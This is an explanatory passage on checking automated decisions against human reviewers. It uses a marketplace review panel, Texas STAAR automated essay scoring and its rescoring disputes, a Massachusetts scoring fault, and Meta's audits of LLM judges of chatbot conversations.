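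The last two procedures both cost about $2.90 per listing if an ordinary label costs $0.83 and an expert's costs $5, so the choice between them may depend on whether experts are available. An expert can also explain the decision, which helps the marketplace correct its guidelines, whereas a three-to-two vote only shows that the guidelines are unclear.

However, the expert sees only the listings that the first two reviewers disagree on. If 10% of listings fool every ordinary reviewer, the first two will agree on the wrong answer for those listings and the expert will never see them. Accuracy then drops to 89.4%, about the same as for a three-person vote. Sending the expert a random share of the unanimous decisions would reveal the problem. The expert should label those listings without seeing the earlier votes, so that the labels can also be used to check the reviewers.

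### When the panel has too little time

The cost rule would send 3,750 listings a week to the panel. Suppose the panel has time for only 2,000 after dealing with appeals and the other cases that people must review by law. The marketplace should then choose the listings with the highest expected savings from review, p × r × L. With r at 80%, a listing with a 5% chance of a $500 error comes before one with a 30% chance of a $50 error, because the expected savings are $20 and $12. If some reviews take longer than others, the team should rank listings by expected savings divided by review time.

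If all errors cost $50, the panel would take the 1,250 listings below 95% confidence and then 750 of the 2,500 in the next group. The other 1,750 would get automatic decisions. Reviewing one of them would save 0.07 × 0.8 × 50 = $2.80 and cost $2.50, so the shortage of panel time costs the marketplace only about $525 a week. The same calculation can support a request for more staff. If the panel had to turn away listings with a 14% chance of error, each extra review would save $5.60.

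Making reviewers work faster is a poor solution if it makes them less accurate. If the share of errors they correct falls from 80% to 50%, the threshold rises from 6.25% to 10%, and the panel should see fewer listings.

A team can fix either the threshold or the number of cases sent to the panel. A fixed threshold sends the panel more work when the model becomes less certain, as it should, but a busy month can create a backlog. A fixed number keeps the workload steady, but in a bad week it leaves out listings that would normally qualify. It also lets sellers flood the panel with borderline listings so that their prohibited ones are less likely to be selected. It is safer to fix the threshold, keep some spare panel capacity, and limit how many of the panel's cases can come from one seller.

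Even a threshold based on percentages may send reviewers more or fewer cases than expected. Transpara's developers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of examinations in the MASAI trial scored 10. The marketplace should try a new threshold on recent listings, including some from its busiest weeks, before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

The marketplace also has to decide whether buyers can see a listing while it waits for the panel. An honest seller loses some sales if the listing is hidden, but a dishonest seller has time to sell if it stays visible. For most products, a short delay with the listing visible probably does little harm. Listings for possible weapons should stay hidden until the panel decides, and the panel should review them first so that honest sellers don't wait long.

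## How agreement checks have worked in use

Since December 2023, Texas has used software to score most written answers in its state school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the procedure. The software, trained on answers that people have scored, gives every English-language answer its first score. At least 25% of the answers then go to human scorers, whose scores are final. Staff compare the software's scores with the human scores every day during scoring.

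### The state's 2024 study

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how agreement checks worked on reading and language-arts tests. Students wrote 9.7 million answers to 16 short-answer questions and 8 essay questions. An automated scoring engine gave 71.8% of the final scores, and people gave the rest without seeing the engine's scores.

The agency sent about 10% of answers to people at random. It also sent them answers for which the engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth, and unusual answers, such as those with many words that weren't in the engine's training data. The agency used two versions of the engine, one trained on earlier data and one retrained on that spring's answers. An answer went to people if either version had low confidence in it, so the low-confidence group grew to about 16% of answers.

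For a short-answer question to pass, the engine's exact agreement with the final human score could be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two people. Its quadratic weighted kappa could be at most 0.10 below theirs, and its average score had to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average. For essays, kappa had to be at least 0.70, with the same limit on the difference in averages. The limit on averages can catch an engine that is consistently too strict, even if its kappa is acceptable.

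On the random sample, all 24 questions passed. These are the averages for the short-answer questions:

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, two people | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Exact agreement, engine and people | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Weighted kappa, two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa, engine and people | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Exact agreement was lower for essays. The engine's score for a student's ideas, on a scale from 0 to 6, matched the final human score on 49% to 59% of essays in the random sample. Most mismatched scores differed by one point, so kappa was still between 0.86 and 0.92.

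These results probably overstate how often the engine agrees with people, because the agency retrained it on part of the same random sample, including about a quarter of the short answers. Even if the engine reproduced all of those scores, it would have matched people on about 83% of the other short answers, which is still close to the human figure. The agency also tested the engine on answers it had kept out of the training, but that test was easier than it should have been because it used mainly answers on which two people had agreed.

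Retraining also makes it harder to detect drift among the human scorers. The agency wants the engine to reflect how people score in the current year. If this year's scorers were stricter than last year's, the retrained engine would become stricter too, and their scores would still agree. Having people rescore some of last year's essays would reveal the change.

### Why low agreement on routed answers is a good sign

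Most questions failed the criteria on the low-confidence answers. A working threshold should produce this result, because it is meant to pick out the answers that the engine is likely to get wrong. If the engine had also matched people on 87% of these answers, the state would have done no better choosing the extra answers by confidence score than choosing them at random.

Leaving aside the unusual answers, about 19% of the short answers had low confidence. Overall agreement was 87.1%, so the engine must have matched people on about 90% of the rest. The low-confidence answers therefore contained about two fifths of the disagreements, which gives a rough idea of how much the threshold helps.

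Pooling the random and low-confidence answers would give an agreement rate of about 78%, much lower than the true rate. Keeping the two groups separate is more useful. If agreement stayed at 87% on the random sample but rose towards that level on the low-confidence answers, the threshold would no longer be useful for finding the engine's mistakes.

Two people also agreed less often on the low-confidence answers, so many of these answers, especially the essays, were hard to score. Two people gave a low-confidence essay the same score on a single scale between 48% and 63% of the time, depending on the question and the scale. The better of the two models inside the engine matched a person about as often, so replacing the engine with one person would do little to improve the scoring of these essays. Texas has two people score each one, and an expert decides if their scores differ by more than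 a point, which should help more.

Some of the unusual answers probably didn't need human review. Experts read about 65,000 answers the software had flagged for unfamiliar words, and on every question they gave at least 97% of them a zero. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these answers to experts. That would save expert time, but experts should still read a small random sample in case students start writing good answers with words the software doesn't recognise.

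### The Dallas rescoring requests

Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas district requested more than 4,600 reviews in 2024, about 43% of which led to more points. In 2025, the district submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% received higher scores. The superintendent described the results from the two years as a pattern.

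Neither percentage is an error rate. Dallas chose which tests to submit and paid $50 for each one whose score didn't rise, so it had a strong incentive to pick tests whose scores looked too low. A review also couldn't lower a score, so it couldn't reveal scores that were too high.

Human rescoring would raise some scores even if the district had picked essays at random and the engine were neither strict nor lenient. In the state's 2024 random sample, the engine's score for ideas differed from the final human score on 41% to 51% of essays. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, rescoring would raise about 20% to 25% of the scores. The agency says rescoring requests also include answers originally scored by people, and many of those scores would rise for the same reason.

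The agency's defence, that only a tiny share of all tests gained points, has a similar weakness. By the end of July 2025, districts and parents had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring, and nearly 6,200 scores had changed. That is 0.2% of all the tests, but it isn't an error rate either, because nobody had rescored the tests that weren't submitted.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests. Scores rose on 85% of them, and nearly 40% gained 4 points or more on a 10-point scale, which is much more than scorers usually differ by. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. Such a large gap seems unlikely to be explained by districts being choosier about which third-grade tests they submitted, though they may have been.

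The state could check whether the engine was too strict by having people rescore several hundred randomly chosen third-grade essays, without seeing the first scores, and counting how many scores rise and how many fall. If the engine was too strict, many more scores would rise than fall.

### The court ruling and later rescoring

Several districts sued in 2024 to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on that year's tests, partly because of the automated scoring engine. They lost on appeal in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), decided by the Fifteenth Court of Appeals. Testing experts testified in support of automated scoring. The districts called no expert and relied on school administrators who found some results surprising.

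The districts also pointed to the scores that had risen on review. The court replied that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'" The same limit applies to the state's own study, which also compares the engine with people. The deciding question was whether the education commissioner had exceeded his legal powers, so the ruling doesn't settle how accurate the engine is.

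The court added that among more than 100 million test questions, some odd results are bound to occur by chance. Chance could explain a strange score at one school, but it is a less convincing explanation for a pattern across a whole grade, such as the third-grade increases the newspaper reported four weeks later.

The districts were also concerned about the large number of zeros on essays, which the 2024 study can't resolve. The software automatically gave a zero to about 10% of essays, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or consisted largely of text copied from the test. It sent none of these essays to human scorers, even as part of the random sample, so the agreement figures don't show whether the zeros were deserved. Most probably were, but having people score a few hundred of these essays would have provided some evidence.

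Rescoring has continued to change schools' ratings. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* reports that six schools in the Arlington district gained a letter grade and 38 others gained points after the district appealed over writing scores. These tests were also selected, so the results show how much a few scores can matter to a school, but not how often the engine is wrong.

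The state agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine doesn't match human scoring closely enough, staff pause scoring, reprogram the engine and rescore every affected answer. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy at the University of Texas, told the newspaper that the rescoring results worry him but aren't decisive evidence that the engine lowers scores. He is more concerned that people will check less carefully over the years.

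In a bigger rescoring in 2026, about 27,200 students gained credit when experts reviewed very short typed answers, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The experts could accept an answer that didn't fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The agency says the engine had scored none of these answers, so the rescoring has no bearing on the engine.

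### A small fault in Massachusetts

In 2025, automated scoring gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests. A teacher discovered the problem.

The fault affected 0.19% of the essays, too few to change an overall agreement rate much. If the software and people normally gave the same score to 60% of essays, and never agreed on the affected ones, overall agreement would fall from 60% to 59.9%. Even if people rescored a random tenth of the essays, or 75,000, the margin of error would be about 0.35 percentage points, three times the drop. The sample would contain about 140 of the affected essays among 30,000 ordinary disagreements.

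Measuring agreement separately for each group of essays would help if the fault was concentrated in one group. If all 1,400 affected essays came from one batch of 5,000, people would have rescored about 500 essays from that batch. Agreement on those would be about 43% instead of 60%, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

If the faulty scores were spread evenly over all the essays, it would be better to count only large differences. If the software and people normally differ by three points or more on 0.1% of essays, a sample of 75,000 would contain about 75 such differences in a normal year, but about 215 if every faulty score differed from the human score by that much.

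A teacher can notice a fault like this because they know roughly what to expect from each student and see the whole class's scores together. But this works only if the teacher happens to reread the essays and compare them with the scores. New Jersey also planned to use automated essay scoring in 2026, and the state would need to break down its agreement figures in the same way to find a fault this small.

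### Meta's audits of its chatbot judges

Meta's judges of chatbot conversations, described earlier, had been in use for more than a year before an audit found that one of their main measures carried no information.

The first reviewer of each conversation works blind, but the more skilled reviewer who settles disagreements sees the judge's reasoning, which could sway them. In Luo and Gao's account, top annotators also audit a sample of decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule those annotators. The team doesn't assume in advance that either side of a disagreement is right, and may respond by correcting a label, revising the guidelines or changing the judge.

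The audits can't find errors that the judge and the first reviewer share unless the auditors also check some conversations on which those two agreed.

The team used these audits to calculate the net detection rate for two kinds of failure. In one, the chatbot could have helped the customer but didn't. In the other, the business had never supplied the information the chatbot needed.

| | Judges, first audit | Judges, second audit | Judges, third audit | Judges, last reported audit | People, last reported audit |
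|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot failed | −0.022 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.611 |
| Information missing | 0.299 | 0.45 | 0.518 | 0.686 | 0.553 |

Because the net detection rate was near zero, engineers couldn't use the judges' figures to tell whether the chatbot was improving. If the chatbot's true failure rate had fallen by 10 percentage points, the measured failure rate would have risen by about 0.2 points. With a net detection rate of 0.550, the measured failure rate would have fallen by 5.5 points.

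The problem was easy to miss because the judges' individual checks looked acceptable. The system records a chatbot failure if any check finds a fault, such as an invented fact or a skipped step in the business's procedure. Suppose there are five independent checks, and each finds 70% of the faults it looks for and raises a false alarm on 10% of other conversations. Each check then has a net detection rate of 0.60. But at least one will raise a false alarm on 41% of the conversations with no fault, and the combined measure has a net detection rate of only 0.39. False alarms alone probably don't explain a rate of zero, but because they accumulate across checks, a team has to audit the combined result as well as each check.

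The judges came to match the auditors much better, but the study can't show why, because the team revised the guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit samples over the same period. The judges, reviewers and auditors also share guidelines and corrected labels, so some of the improvement may come from the judges learning the auditors' habits, including any mistaken ones.

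The human reviewers improved too. Over four and a half months of continuous auditing on one chatbot, their net detection rates rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on four measures, while the judge's rose by 0.17 to 0.55. Investigations of sudden drops seem to have helped the reviewers. The share of failed conversations they identified on one product recovered from 0.58 to 0.80, and the share of missing-information cases they identified on another recovered from 0.24 to 0.81. A figure that is unusually low by chance tends to rise again on its own, but the second recovery was large enough that it probably had a real cause.

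All of this evidence is observational and comes from one company, with no comparison group. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals for the differences between judges and people, so it is unclear whether the judges were better at spotting missing information (0.686 against 0.553). If each figure came from 200 conversations, 50 of which had the problem, the gap would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The rise from −0.022 to 0.550 would be too large to be due to chance with samples of that size.

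### When reviewers stop disagreeing with the auditors

The audits of that one chatbot continued for another ten weeks without further improvement. Almost every figure stayed within 0.05 of its earlier level, though the judge's figure for missing information fell by 0.07. After that, as mentioned earlier, the human reviewers' labels stopped disagreeing with the auditors', and Luo and Gao declared the reviewers' accuracy unmeasurable.

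The formula would have given the reviewers a perfect net detection rate of 1, but Luo and Gao are right to be suspicious, because reviewers and auditors who normally differ on 10% of conversations would agree on 100 in a row by chance only about once in 40,000 tries.

Luo and Gao don't say what caused the change. The auditors may have begun to see the reviewers' labels and accept them, or someone may have copied those labels into the reference by mistake. The team could check by having auditors relabel some conversations without seeing the earlier labels. It could also plant a few wrong labels among the reviewers' and count how many the auditors correct.

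If the auditors' labels only repeat the reviewers', a judge's net detection rate measures how well the judge agrees with the ordinary reviewers, whose accuracy nobody knows, rather than how well it finds real failures.
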